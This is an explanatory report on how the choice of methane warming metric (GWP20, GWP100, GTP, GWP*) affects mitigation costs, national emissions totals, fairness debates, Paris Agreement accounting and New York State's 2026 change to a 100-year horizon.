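Harmsen and colleagues assumed a single worldwide carbon market, in which emitting a tonne of methane costs the same everywhere. Reisinger and Stroombergen made the same assumption but noted that no country had yet put a direct price on all its farm emissions. When they left farming out of the market altogether, global costs rose by 15% to 50%. Leaving it out only until 2050 raised costs by 0% to 10%.

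These figures make the choice between GWPs look minor, but they also suggest that the metric could matter more than the models show. If farmers accepted a methane price based on a low weight but blocked one based on a high weight, the low weight could be cheaper, even though it costs more in the models. In the same study, a 100-year GTP added 5% to 20% to costs, which could be less than the cost of leaving farming out.

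The models also differ in how much companies know about the future. In three of the four that Harmsen and colleagues compared, companies plan for the whole century at once. In the fourth, IMAGE, they decide year by year using the current weight, and methane cuts can grow by at most 2.5% to 5% of baseline emissions a year. At 2.5% a year, halving methane emissions takes 20 years. A GTP aimed at 2100 delays the cuts, so companies in IMAGE cannot catch up by the end of the century. Meeting the 2°C target with this metric cost 5.3% more than with Kyoto's weights in IMAGE and 4.7% less in MESSAGE. Without the limit on how fast cuts can grow, it was the cheapest metric in IMAGE too.

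It also matters how well companies can predict what governments will do. Reisinger and Stroombergen warn that if countries adopted a weight that rises over time and then abandoned it after a few decades, they would either pay more or miss the target. A company that doubted the weight would rise would have good reason to delay its methane cuts even longer than the models predict.

The tests also favour some metrics by design. Sarofim and Giordano caution that the structure of such a test can drive its result. A model that only has to meet a limit in 2100 assigns no value to a cooler 2030s or to the cleaner air from early methane cuts, which are the main reasons people give for using GWP20. The finding that GWP20 costs more than GWP100 therefore shows only that it is a more expensive way to meet a limit in 2100, and doesn't address the case for slowing warming soon.

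### What would settle it

The most useful evidence on the cost of a rising weight would be how fast methane cuts grow once companies have to pay for their emissions. Records from gas producers that face leak fees, and from farms that get paid to use methane-reducing feed or capsules, could show whether IMAGE's limit of 2.5% to 5% a year is realistic. A weight that rises towards a target year could save a few per cent of the global cost if cuts can grow much faster than that, but would probably cost more than GWP100 if they can't.

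For warming, it would help to know how often governments and companies trade one gas for the other. Researchers could use national plans and carbon-market records to add up the CO2 emitted in exchange for methane cuts. If the total is small, the metric mostly affects reported emissions, and switching metrics would change the climate only if governments also changed their targets. If it is large, modellers should rerun the comparison using countries' CO2-equivalent pledges, leave out farming wherever it is exempt today, and let the temperature vary.

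## Which countries gain or lose under each metric

Changing the metric can double one country's reported emissions while barely changing the world's total costs. Under a fixed weight, the choice of weight matters most to countries with large herds or leaking gas fields. GWP* depends mostly on changes in emissions, so a country's past emissions matter as much as the size of its herd.

### Two emitters under three fixed weights

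Nearly half of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions are methane. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand's Greenhouse Gas Inventory* (2026), the country emitted 75.8 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent in 2024, before subtracting what its forests absorbed. Methane made up 48%, CO2 41% and nitrous oxide 9%. The inventory uses GWP100 with the IPCC's 2013 values, so finding the total under another metric takes four steps:

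1. Methane's 48% is 36.4 Mt of CO2-equivalent. Dividing by its weight of 28 gives 1.30 Mt of methane.
2. Nitrous oxide's 9% is 6.8 Mt of CO2-equivalent. Dividing by its weight of 265 gives about 0.026 Mt of nitrous oxide.
3. CO2's 41% is 31.1 Mt, which is the same under every metric.
4. The 2021 weights from the IPCC turn the tonnes back into CO2-equivalent. For methane of unspecified origin they are 81.2 (GWP20), 27.9 (GWP100) and 5.38 (GTP100). For nitrous oxide they are 273, 273 and 233.

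| New Zealand, 2024, Mt of CO2-equivalent | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CO2 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Methane | 105.5 | 36.3 | 7.0 |
| Nitrous oxide | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 143.6 | 74.4 | 44.1 |
| Methane's share | 73% | 49% | 16% |

The table leaves out the last 2% of emissions, which includes refrigerants. Compared with GWP100, GWP20 almost doubles New Zealand's total, and GTP100 lowers it by two-fifths.

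The European Union, which makes one climate pledge for all its members, emits mostly CO2. Figures in Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, imply that its 28 members at the time emitted about 8 tonnes of CO2 per person in 2015, plus methane worth 1.0 tonne under GWP100. New Zealanders emitted about the same amount of CO2 per person, but their methane came to 8.3 tonnes. For these two gases together, the totals are:

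| Tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person, 2015 | GWP20 | GWP100 | GTP100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| New Zealand | 32.1 | 16.3 | 9.6 |

The average New Zealander emitted almost three times as much as the average European under GWP20, but only about a sixth more under GTP100. Switching from GWP100 to GWP20 raises the European figure by 21% and New Zealand's by 97%.

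Raising methane's weight increases a country's base-year total as well as its current one. A percentage target therefore becomes easier to meet if methane has fallen faster or risen more slowly than CO2 since the base year, and harder to meet if the opposite is true. New Zealand's farm emissions, which are mostly methane, rose by 9% between 1990 and 2024, while its energy emissions, mostly CO2, rose by 20%. A higher methane weight would therefore make its record since 1990 look better. Since 2005, farm emissions have fallen by 6% and energy emissions by 17%, so the same weight would make its record since 2005 look worse.

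Brazil, which has a very large cattle herd, has long objected to the GWP. Its 2015 pledge to cut emissions to 37% below 2005 levels by 2025 uses GWP100, but the government has also published national totals under the GTP. It argues that the GWP overstates the effect of short-lived gases, especially methane, and so leads countries to make the wrong cuts. Brazil's methane emissions count as 2.2 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person under GWP100 but about 0.4 under GTP100. Brazil would benefit from a switch to GTP100, but scientists with no stake in cattle make the same case when the goal is to limit temperature. Brazil does not gain from every alternative to GWP100, however, because its methane emissions have been growing and GWP* counts growth heavily.

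### National figures under GWP*

Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner of Climate Analytics examined how national figures change under a metric that depends on past emissions. They took each country's emissions from PRIMAP-hist, a database of historical emissions, and its population from the World Bank. For GWP*, they used the simple 2018 formula, which ignores the level of emissions.

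The first two columns in the table are theirs. The other two, calculated from the first two, show how much each country's methane emissions must have changed over the 20 years and what the revised 2021 formula would give.

| Methane per person, 2015, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | GWP100 | GWP*, simple formula | Change in emissions over 20 years | GWP*, revised formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
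| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | +2% | 3.1 |
| Russia | 6.5 | 8.0 | +33% | 8.6 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 | −8% | −0.5 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 | −12% | −0.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 | −14% | −0.9 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 | +34% | 3.0 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | +58% | 2.2 |
| Fiji | 1.1 | −0.3 | −5% | 0.1 |
| European Union | 1.0 | −2.2 | −31% | −1.6 |
| Senegal | 0.8 | 1.2 | +43% | 1.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 | +5% | 0.2 |

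Australia has the third-highest figure under GWP100 but ties with the European Union for the lowest under the simple GWP* formula, even though it emits about five times as much methane per person. The United States moves below China under GWP*, although it emits almost twice as much methane per person.

Some of these results depend on the version of the formula. The revised version also counts the level of emissions, which raises New Zealand's figure from 0.9 to 3.1 and Australia's from −2.2 to −0.5. But the broad pattern still holds. Under the revised formula, a country's figure is higher than under GWP100 only if its methane emissions have grown by more than about 20% in 20 years, and it is negative if they have fallen by more than about 6%.

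### The charge of grandfathering

Grandfathering emissions means granting future entitlements in proportion to past emissions. Rogelj and Schleussner argue that GWP* does this whenever a government applies it to a single country, because the country's own past emissions become the baseline. A country that has always emitted a lot has to account mainly for increases, while a poor country with low past emissions has to account in full for the growth in emissions that comes with feeding and employing more people.

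If every government adopted net zero under GWP* as its target for methane, New Zealand would have to cut its 8.3 tonnes per person by only about 0.3% a year, and India would have to cut its 0.4 tonnes at the same rate. The average New Zealander could then go on emitting about 20 times as much methane as the average Indian.

Rogelj and Schleussner also think that holding methane emissions steady is not enough for any country. Warming from CO2 is practically irreversible, so governments can only share out the remaining budget. Methane's warming fades once emissions fall, and ways to cut them already exist. They conclude that the world should cut methane emissions as far as it can and share the small remainder fairly.

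They then replaced each country's own past with other baselines and called the results eGWP*. In tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person, their calculation comes down to:

eGWP* = 5 × (the country's methane per person − baseline)

Three of the baselines give everyone in the world an equal share of a global total. One uses the world's 2015 methane emissions. Another uses a total 10% lower, because in the climate model used, a 10% fall over 20 years keeps methane's warming constant. The strictest of the three uses half the 2015 total, roughly the level reached in the most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios. The last baseline is zero, which makes a country account for all its methane.

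They found that China's methane emissions were close to an equal share of the world's, so a world average of about 1.3 tonnes per person is a reasonable approximation. With that figure, the formula gives:

| Baseline | New Zealand | United States | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own emissions 20 years earlier (GWP*) | 0.9 | −1.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Equal share of 2015 emissions | 35 | 5.0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
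| Equal share, 10% lower | 36 | 5.7 | 0.2 | −3.9 |
| Equal share, 50% lower | 38 | 8.3 | 2.8 | −1.3 |
| Zero | 42 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

### Why New Zealand's figure can differ fortyfold

Rogelj and Schleussner report that New Zealand's methane figure per person can be up to 40 times larger with a fairness-based baseline than with GWP*. With a baseline of zero, the formula treats all of the country's methane as new and multiplies it by five. That turns 8.3 tonnes per person into about 42, which is five times what the average New Zealander emits in CO2. When the baseline is the country's own past emissions, very little methane counts as new, because emissions in 2015 were only slightly higher than 20 years earlier.

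The gap of about 40 tonnes is real, but the multiple describes it poorly because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. By 2016 New Zealand's emissions were slightly lower than 20 years earlier, so its GWP* figure was negative and no multiple makes sense. With the revised formula, the 2015 figures would be about 38 tonnes and 3.1 tonnes, a twelvefold difference.

The per-person baselines also give India a negative figure under all three equal shares. At −4.5 tonnes for each of its more than 1.3 billion people, the total would be close to −6 billion tonnes a year. If India could sell that amount as credits, other countries could emit 6 billion tonnes of CO2 without anyone cutting methane. This would not help the climate, though some people would welcome it as a transfer from rich countries to poor ones.

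### The reply from the developers of GWP*

Seven scientists, including several who developed GWP*, replied in the same journal with *Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021). They mainly argue that the effect comes from the physics of short-lived gases, because any metric that distinguishes a rising methane source from a steady one will give different figures to countries with different emissions histories. The CGTP does this, as do sustained-emission GTPs and methods that find the CO2 emissions that would produce the same radiative forcing. On this view, GWP* only made a well-known effect easier to calculate.

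Cain and colleagues also separate measuring warming from assigning responsibility for it. A metric helps governments evaluate their options but does not determine which they should choose. GWP* does not imply that every country should aim for net zero under it, or that past methane emissions should be forgiven. They say that Rogelj and Schleussner assumed a particular policy and then blamed the metric for that policy's unfairness. GWP* could even make historical responsibility easier to discuss, because it puts the warming from past methane and past CO2 on the same scale.

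Critics of Rogelj and Schleussner object to the word "grandfathering" because it blurs the difference between past emissions and past warming. Two of the three works that Rogelj and Schleussner cite against grandfathering do not separate short-lived from long-lived gases. The third suggests dividing the remaining warming before 2°C among countries, which requires measuring how much warming each country causes.

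They add that the same charge applies to CO2, because net zero also leaves past warming in place. Expecting only methane emitters to undo their past warming, which Lynch and colleagues had already called unfair, is a value judgement. It is also a value judgement to call warming "avoidable" if a country could prevent it by cutting methane, but not if a country could prevent it by removing CO2 from the air.

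Keeping GWP100 can be unfair too. Cain and colleagues point out that it gives no extra credit to a source that has just halved its methane emissions and no extra penalty to a new source.

The reply also disputes the claim that the Paris Agreement was built on GWP100. The treaty names no metric, and governments decided in 2018 to use GWP100 for reporting national emissions, not for setting targets. GWP100 is also less stable than it looks, since the IPCC's values for methane have ranged from 21 to 34, depending on the report and on whether they include carbon-cycle feedbacks.

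Rogelj and Schleussner (2021), in their *Reply to Comment on* the original paper, rejected some of these claims.

### How well each side's case holds up

Rogelj and Schleussner's 11 examples are too few to support their main claim, that GWP* would put most developing countries at a disadvantage. Brazil, China and Senegal have higher figures under GWP* than under GWP100, but India and Fiji have lower ones. The largest rise per person is in Russia, a major oil and gas producer. GWP* favours countries whose methane emissions are steady or falling. These include all the developed countries in the sample, so GWP* does tend to put developing countries at a disadvantage, but growth in emissions explains the results better than income does.

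The reply is right about the physics. New Zealand's figure of 42 tonnes does not describe the warming its methane added in 2015. Releasing 42 tonnes of CO2 per person would have warmed the planet far more than keeping a herd at the same size. The eGWP* figures mix a measurement with a judgement about how much a country should be allowed to emit, so it is hard to tell which of the two has changed.

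Cain and colleagues are also right that the choice of interval does not change the running total. Rogelj and Schleussner call the 20-year interval arbitrary and say that a one-year interval would make the zero-baseline figures 20 times higher. That is true for a single year, but New Zealand's total is 830 tonnes per person either way, or 100 years of its GWP100 emissions. It is counted as 41.5 tonnes a year for 20 years under the 20-year interval and all at once under the one-year interval. The timing would still matter to a government with a target for one particular year.

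The 830-tonne figure also supports the reply's case on responsibility. New Zealand's methane has caused roughly as much warming per person as a century of its CO2 emissions at the 2015 rate. The same calculation gives about 230 tonnes for the United States, 120 for China, 100 for the European Union and 40 for India. GWP* gives similar figures if the count starts when the emissions did. The countries then rank in the same order as under GWP100, and past emitters are not excused for their earlier emissions. The apparent grandfathering in the 2015 figures comes from starting the count in 1995.

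The reply is weaker on how governments use totals. Most countries have promised to cut their total emissions or bring them to net zero, so how they calculate the total partly determines what they have to do. If a government replaced GWP100 with GWP* and kept its net-zero promise, its obligation on methane would shrink without any debate about responsibility. The government could tighten its target to compensate, but ministers under pressure from farmers would have little reason to do so. This is a good reason to change targets and metrics together, but a weaker reason to reject GWP* altogether.

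Comparing steady methane warming with net-zero CO2 also overlooks a difference in current emissions. Once every country reaches net-zero CO2, only their past emissions are unequal, but when every country holds its methane warming steady, some go on emitting 20 times as much per person as others. Defenders can answer that warming left by old CO2 and warming kept up by new methane have the same effect on the atmosphere, and that both take up part of the temperature rise governments are willing to allow. But a country can give up its methane share within a few decades by emitting less, while a country with a large stock of past CO2 cannot do the same without expensive removal. This is a reason to treat the two gases differently if responsibility depends on what a country can still do about its warming, but not if it depends only on the warming.

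Grandfathering also occurs outside GWP*. According to *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, many calculations of a country's fair share start from its current emissions and move gradually towards an equitable level. High emitters therefore get larger allocations in the early years, even when the method is meant to be fair, and this affects judgements of 2030 pledges most.

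Equal shares per person can also be disputed. Farming, forestry and fishing provide more than four-fifths of New Zealand's goods exports, so much of the methane behind its 8.3 tonnes comes from producing milk and meat for people elsewhere. A per-person baseline counts all of it against New Zealanders. If New Zealand cut its herd and other countries raised more cattle to replace the exports, its figure would fall but the world's emissions might not.

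### Negative methane totals as offsets

The most practical danger is that a country could use a negative methane figure to cancel out its CO2. The European Union's methane figure for 2015 under GWP* is −2.2 tonnes per person, about a quarter the size of its CO2 emissions. Subtracting this from its CO2 emissions would make the EU appear to have cut them by a quarter without burning any less coal, oil or gas. Rogelj and Schleussner also calculate that if New Zealand halved its methane between 2015 and 2035, it would gain an allowance equal to 2.5 times its annual CO2 emissions. New Zealand's 2025 law sets a much smaller cut and does not let methane count towards its net-zero target for other gases, so the calculation illustrates what such rules could allow and does not predict what New Zealand will do.

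The negative figure reflects a real effect, because falling methane emissions lower the temperature and could balance the warming from that much CO2. But the balance is temporary, and once the European Union's methane emissions stop falling, its figure rises back above zero within 20 years. The allowance then ends, although a country that has used it to delay its CO2 cuts still has to make them, and the CO2 it released in the meantime stays in the air. Offsetting CO2 this way also uses up cooling that the world needs if it overshoots 1.5°C. A large part of the European Union's credit in 2015 would have been for cuts made in the 1990s and 2000s, before the Paris Agreement existed.

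A different problem arises if countries can choose their own metric. In 2015 the United States had about 320 million people and China about 1.37 billion, so their combined methane emissions were:

| Billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 2015 | United States | China | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both use GWP100 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Both use GWP*, simple formula | −0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Each uses the metric with the lower figure | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

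The two metrics happen to agree on the total for the pair. But if each country picks the metric that suits it, more than half of that total goes uncounted. This is the strongest argument Rogelj and Schleussner make for a common rule, and it doesn't depend on any view about historical fairness. They think a tonne of a gas should count the same in every country unless governments agree on a reliable way to convert between approaches. They would therefore use GWP* only for the world as a whole.

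Existing agreements make a piecemeal switch riskier. *When you wish upon a (GWP) star*, a study of how warming metrics shape environmental governance, notes that governments designed emissions trading schemes and national pledges around GWP100. Nobody knows how a new metric would affect those schemes and pledges, or whether the effects would be fair.

### How farm groups and campaigners use the argument

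New Zealand's farm lobby argues that methane targets are stricter than necessary because a steady herd adds little further warming. That conclusion follows only if a country has no duty to reduce warming it has already caused. GWP* cannot establish that, and its developers do not claim that it does.

The word "cooling" is also disputed. Rogelj and Schleussner object to claims that cutting methane cools the planet, because it only reduces warming that the same emitters caused earlier. Cain and colleagues reply that the criticised article never used the phrase "global cooling". Both sides accept that temperatures fall when methane emissions do, but they disagree about whether to compare the result with today's temperature or with a world without the methane. So a farmer who says that a smaller herd cools the planet and a campaigner who says that the herd still warms it can both be right.

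Campaigners tend to make the opposite mistake and treat the metric as if it were the policy. As Cain and colleagues point out, people who want to show that rich countries emit a disproportionate amount of methane can do so without a metric, by reporting tonnes of methane per person, which doesn't depend on the choice of weight.

Researchers have also disagreed over Ireland's goal of temperature neutrality. A 2025 study used Ireland to critically examine whether a country should base its climate policy on causing no additional warming. A critic responded that the approach would suit Ireland and other countries with high methane emissions. Duffy (2026), replying for the original team, called the critic's case clear but selective and attributed much of the criticism to misunderstanding.

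### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test the claim about developing countries by calculating the revised GWP* for every country instead of 11. They would need good estimates of past methane emissions, because the formula subtracts about 4.25 times the emissions of 20 years earlier. If New Zealand's estimate for 1995 were 10% too low, its true figure for 2015 would be about −0.4 tonnes per person instead of 3.1. An error of the same size in both years would change the result by only 10%. New Zealand recalculates its whole series back to 1990 every year to keep it consistent, but for a country with sparse early records, a mistake could make the result far too high or too low.

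Better records of carbon trading would show whether the offset problem occurs in practice. If governments never let negative methane figures count against CO2, the problem does not arise, and the remaining dispute is about how to present national totals. Climate models can also estimate how much each country's methane has warmed the planet since 1850, 1990 or 2015, and the two sides would probably agree on most of those estimates.

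No one can use the models to determine which of those years is the right one to start from. Starting in 1850 holds people responsible for emissions that their great-grandparents could not have known were harmful, while starting in 2015 excuses countries that built up large herds and gas industries long after scientists had begun to warn about warming. Measurements also cannot settle whether the methane from exported milk belongs to the country that produced the milk or the one that imported it, or whether an Indian farmer is entitled to as much methane as a New Zealand one.

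## Can a weight be changed after targets are set?

If governments revise methane's weight partway through a commitment to cut emissions, a country can miss its target even though its emissions went exactly as planned. Gillenwater's guide for emissions accountants, *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (2010, since updated), compares this to "moving the net after you already kicked the ball". But if governments never revise the weight, they keep using a number that scientists know is out of date.

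### The United Nations rules

Governments have mostly kept the weights fixed within a commitment period and updated them between periods. Kyoto's first period, from 2008 to 2012, used the IPCC's 1995 values, with methane at 21. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, used the 2007 values, with methane at 25. Under the Paris Agreement, countries must add up their emissions using the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013, with methane at 28, or later 100-year values "from a subsequent IPCC assessment report as agreed upon" by the parties.

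Gillenwater takes this to mean that the values will follow each new IPCC report, but governments must also agree on an update before it takes effect. The IPCC published new values in 2021 and presented its findings on metrics to governments at a UN workshop in 2023, but the UN talks on common metrics have so far left the 2013 values in place. New Zealand's 2026 inventory still uses 28 for methane.

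Governments can replace methane's weight of 28 with a newer 100-year value by an ordinary decision, but moving to GWP20 or the GTP would require rewriting the rule. They can report totals under other metrics only as extra information beside the GWP100 total.

Take a country that emits exactly 1 million tonnes (Mt) of methane every year. It reports 21 Mt of CO2-equivalent under Kyoto's first set of weights, 25 Mt under the second and 28 Mt under the Paris rules, an increase of a third without any extra gas. Suppose it has also cut its CO2 from 50 Mt to 40 Mt, after promising to bring its total 14% below the base year:

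| Methane's weight | Base-year total, Mt | Total now, Mt | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 71 | 61 | 14.1% |
| 25 | 75 | 65 | 13.3% |
| 28 | 78 | 68 | 12.8% |

The country keeps its promise at a weight of 21 but narrowly breaks it at 25 and 28, because the methane it did not cut makes up more of the total at the higher weights. A target of 12.8% at the new weight would require the same 10 Mt of CO2 cuts as the old target.

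The error is much larger if somebody updates only current emissions. The new total of 68 Mt is just 4% below the old base-year total of 71 Mt, and a fixed cap of 61 Mt, set when the weight was 21, would be 7 Mt too low. An update therefore has to cover the base year and any caps too.

Keeping an old weight also has a drawback. A carbon market that still used 21 would give a landfill operator a quarter less credit for each tonne of captured methane than one that used 28. But van den Berg and colleagues found that updating the 100-year values hardly changed the path of global methane emissions, so waiting a few years until a commitment period ends does little harm. Changing the time horizon has a larger effect. With the 20-year weight from the same 2013 report, 84, the country in the example would have cut its emissions by only 7.5%.

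### What a new metric does to the Paris goals

Article 2 of the Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Article 4 calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and some scientists have suggested using GWP\* to measure that balance. In *Inconsistencies when applying novel metrics for emissions accounting to the Paris agreement*, Schleussner, Nauels and colleagues (2019) tested whether achieving the balance measured this way would also meet the temperature goal in Article 2.

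The study varied the emissions in a standard scenario that limits warming to about 1.5°C. In one set of paths, CO2 emissions fell each year from 2020 by 1.3% to 3.5% of their 2020 level, and methane emissions by 0% to 10%. The study calculated when each path reached net zero under the two metrics and used a simple climate model to estimate the resulting temperatures.

| | Net zero under GWP100 | Net zero under GWP\* |
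| --- | --- | --- |
| Date in the original scenario | later | about 35 years earlier |
| Temperature if the world stays at net zero | falls | stays level at best |
| Peak warming if reached around 2050 | close to 1.5°C | about 1.8°C |
| Peak warming if reached by 2100 | not significantly above 2°C | above 2°C on some paths |

Both columns use the same emissions from the original scenario, so the 35-year difference comes entirely from the metric. Because GWP\* counts falling methane emissions as negative CO2, the total reaches zero while the world is still emitting a good deal of CO2.

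In another set of paths, methane fell slowly until 2050 and then by 5% of its 2050 level each year. Under the simple GWP\* formula with a weight of 28, a fall of 100 Mt in annual methane emissions over 20 years counts as −14 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, more than a third of the 39 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2023. With that credit, the world could reach net zero while still emitting 14 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Article 4 doesn't require countries to stay at net zero, so they could claim to have met it. The credit would end once methane stopped falling, and the CO2 would go on warming the planet. This can't happen under GWP100, because any remaining methane counts as a positive number, so CO2 has to reach zero before the total can.

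The most worrying paths depend on governments holding emissions constant once they first reach net zero. Governments that still cared about Article 2 would presumably notice that temperatures were rising and respond. Schleussner and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that nobody can count on such action, since Article 4 doesn't require it. They conclude that using GWP\* would require rewording Article 4. In their view, any new wording must be sufficient to meet the temperature goal and to bring temperatures back down if warming passes 1.5°C.

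Researchers on both sides had already warned against combining a new metric with the old net-zero date. They disagree about whether Article 4 of the Paris Agreement ever had a fixed meaning. Cain and other developers of GWP\* argue that it didn't, because the treaty names no metric. They also argue that using GWP\* doesn't commit anyone to reaching net zero as measured by GWP\*.

Schleussner and colleagues have a point that GWP100 is the best guide to what negotiators thought "balance" would involve, since the scenarios and the assessment of pledges that governments had before Paris used it. Their appeal to the treaty's phrase "best available science" is less convincing. In Article 4 the phrase describes how fast emissions should fall after their peak, and the IPCC's 2013 report, the science available at the time, assessed the GTP as well as the GWP and recommended neither. Still, the treaty's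 wording matters less than the 35 years. Reading Article 4 with GWP\* while keeping the same temperature goal requires bringing the date forward, probably with a separate requirement for CO2.

### New York's 20-year law

New York State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 weighted greenhouse gases by their warming over 20 years, which gives methane about three times the weight it has over 100 years. The act required emissions to fall 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 and 85% by 2050. It also counted methane leaks in other states from producing gas for New York. Robert Howarth, whose estimates had started the shale gas dispute, helped write the methane standard.

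The first serious attempt to change the horizon came in spring 2023. Kevin Parker and Didi Barrett, who chaired the legislature's energy committees, introduced bills for a 100-year scale, and Governor Kathy Hochul pushed for the change in budget talks. According to *Hochul backs last minute bid to undercut state's climate law* (2023), supporters included the Business Council and the gas utilities National Grid and National Fuel, who noted that the federal government uses a 100-year scale. National Grid said it had not lobbied on the bill itself. Hochul's office worried about the cost of its planned "cap-and-invest" program, under which polluters would buy a limited number of emission permits.

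*Hochul Throws Climate 'Grenade' Into Budget Talks* (Kinniburgh, 2023) reported the governor's estimate that natural gas would cost up to 79% more, and gasoline 61% more, under New York's accounting than under conventional methods if the state adopted Washington State's carbon price. The comparison holds the price per tonne of CO2-equivalent fixed, so the charge on a tonne of methane triples when that tonne counts for three times as much.

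Opponents of New York's change from a 20-year to a 100-year count made a similar mistake with tonnes. Kinniburgh first calculated that the change would reduce the cuts the state had to make in the 2020s by about a third, from 134 Mt to 86 Mt, but later added a note that the two figures are in different units and cannot be compared directly. Percentages are easier to compare. From 1990 to 2019, the state's emissions fell by 7% on the 20-year count and 13% on the 100-year count. To reach the 2030 target, it would have had to cut its 2019 emissions by another 35% on the 20-year count or 31% on the 100-year count. If all gases fell in proportion, the change would have made the target only somewhat easier. It would have had a bigger effect on where the cuts fell, because methane's share of the state's emissions would have dropped from over a third to 13%, greatly reducing the pressure to use less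 natural gas.

Governor Hochul dropped her support for the change on 5 April, the day she received a protest letter from about two dozen scientists at Cornell, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Habitat's *Gov. Hochul Drops Support for Watering Down State's Climate Law*. At the time, only New York and Maryland used a 20-year count.

She tried again in 2026, after environmental groups sued the state for missing its 2024 deadline for regulations and a judge ordered it to issue them. Senate Republicans already had their own bill for a 100-year count. In February Doreen Harris, head of the state's energy research agency, sent the governor's office a memo, Harris (2026), *Likely Costs of CLCPA Compliance*, estimating that full compliance would cost some upstate households more than $4,100 a year by 2031, or more than $2,400 after rebates. Harris blamed the 2030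 deadline, federal policy and the state's accounting, including a 20-year horizon that she said did not fit the Paris rulebook. The rulebook governs how countries report to the United Nations, however, and leaves a state free to choose the metric for its own limits.

The memo doesn't separate the cost of the 20-year horizon from the rest, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Harris multiplied each fuel's emissions by a permit price of about $178 a tonne. The state counted 0.095 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for each million British thermal units (MMBtu) of natural gas. Burning that much gas releases about 0.053 tonnes of CO2. If producing and transporting it releases another 0.005 tonnes of CO2, in line with Howarth's figures, the remaining 0.037 tonnes of CO2-equivalent comes from methane, which would count for a third as much over 100 years.

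| What New York counts | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent per MMBtu | Charge at $178 a tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-year weight, with leaks in other states | 0.095 | $16.96 |
| 100-year weight, with leaks in other states | about 0.070 | about $12.50 |
| 100-year weight, without emissions in other states | about 0.053 | about $9.50 |

Changing the horizon alone would lower the charge on gas by about a quarter, and both changes together would lower it by more than two-fifths. The charge on gasoline would change less, because a larger share of its emissions is CO2 from the engine. The estimate assumes a constant permit price, but the price would depend on the cap and how hard it was to meet.

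Critics questioned the starting figure. In *New York agency memo presents unrealistic cap-and-invest scenario not under consideration*, the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the state had never proposed the program Harris modelled. *New York's Climate Law*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, said the agency's memo may show roughly what the 2030 target would cost, but not what a well-designed program would. The center also criticised both sides for looking at how the count affected the state's score. Its figures suggest that neither horizon is an obvious choice, since a 20-year count captures about 80% of methane's lifetime impact but less than 10% of CO2's.

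The legislature agreed to the change on 26 May 2026 as part of the budget. The vote was 52 to 11 in the Senate and 109 to 34 in the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* (2026). Hochul signed it two days later. The amendment changed "twenty-year" to "one hundred-year" in the legal definition of CO2-equivalent. The state no longer counts emissions from producing imported fuels or the CO2 from burning biofuels. A goal of cutting emissions 60% by 2040, "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective", replaces the 2030 target.

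Grist's *New York backtracked on its climate goals. Here's why* reports that the warming counted from livestock and landfills will fall by two-thirds, and that leaving out imported fuels cuts the state's apparent total by about 15%. Even with both changes, New York would not have been on track for its old 2030 target.

Changing one definition also means rewriting many other rules. National Law Review's *New York Budget Amends the State's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* lists affected regulations on emissions reporting, refrigerants and sulfur hexafluoride, and predicts that the change will affect permits the state had refused under the old count. Moving from a 20-year horizon to a 100-year one also raises some weights and lowers others. Sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, lasts thousands of years, so its weight rises by more than a third.

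As of November 2026, the amendments and the 85% target for 2050 remain in place, and the state has not yet issued its regulations, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Eight Things New York Can Do To Meet Its Climate Goals* (2026). The regulations are now due by the end of 2028, which removes the basis of the environmental groups' lawsuit.

### Correcting a weight or changing the goal

New York's gas figures contain an example of each kind of change. In 2025, before the legislature acted, state officials lowered the emissions they counted for natural gas from 0.095 to 0.088 tonnes per MMBtu. The memo attributes such changes to new estimates of the emissions from producing and transporting fuel. Officials were still estimating how much heat the gas would trap over 20 years, but with better data. Lawmakers then replaced 20 years with 100, which changed the quantity being estimated. Measurements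 of leaks could not have settled that choice.

The same test works for the United Nations weights. Methane's weight went from 21 to 28, but both numbers compare the heat trapped over 100 years. GWP20 changes the period, the GTP compares a different effect, and GWP\* adds a baseline. Adopting any of these three metrics requires deciding what the weight is for.

Some revisions are harder to classify. In 2013 the IPCC gave methane a 100-year weight of 28 without certain carbon-cycle feedbacks and 34 with them, and thought that including them probably gave the better estimate. Governments use 28. Both figures answer the same question, so moving to 34 would have been a correction, but someone still had to decide whether the science was ready. The size of a change doesn't reliably show what kind of change it is, since this one would have raised methane's weight by 21%, more than the move from 25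 to 28 did.

Correcting a weight can still break a promise, as the example of the constant methane emitter shows. Changing a goal can be legitimate, and New York's lawmakers had the authority to choose a weaker target and replaced the 2030 target openly. Rachel Spector, a lawyer for the groups that sued, complained that Hochul was giving herself "grade inflation." Her complaint has more force for targets that kept the same number while the method of counting emissions changed.

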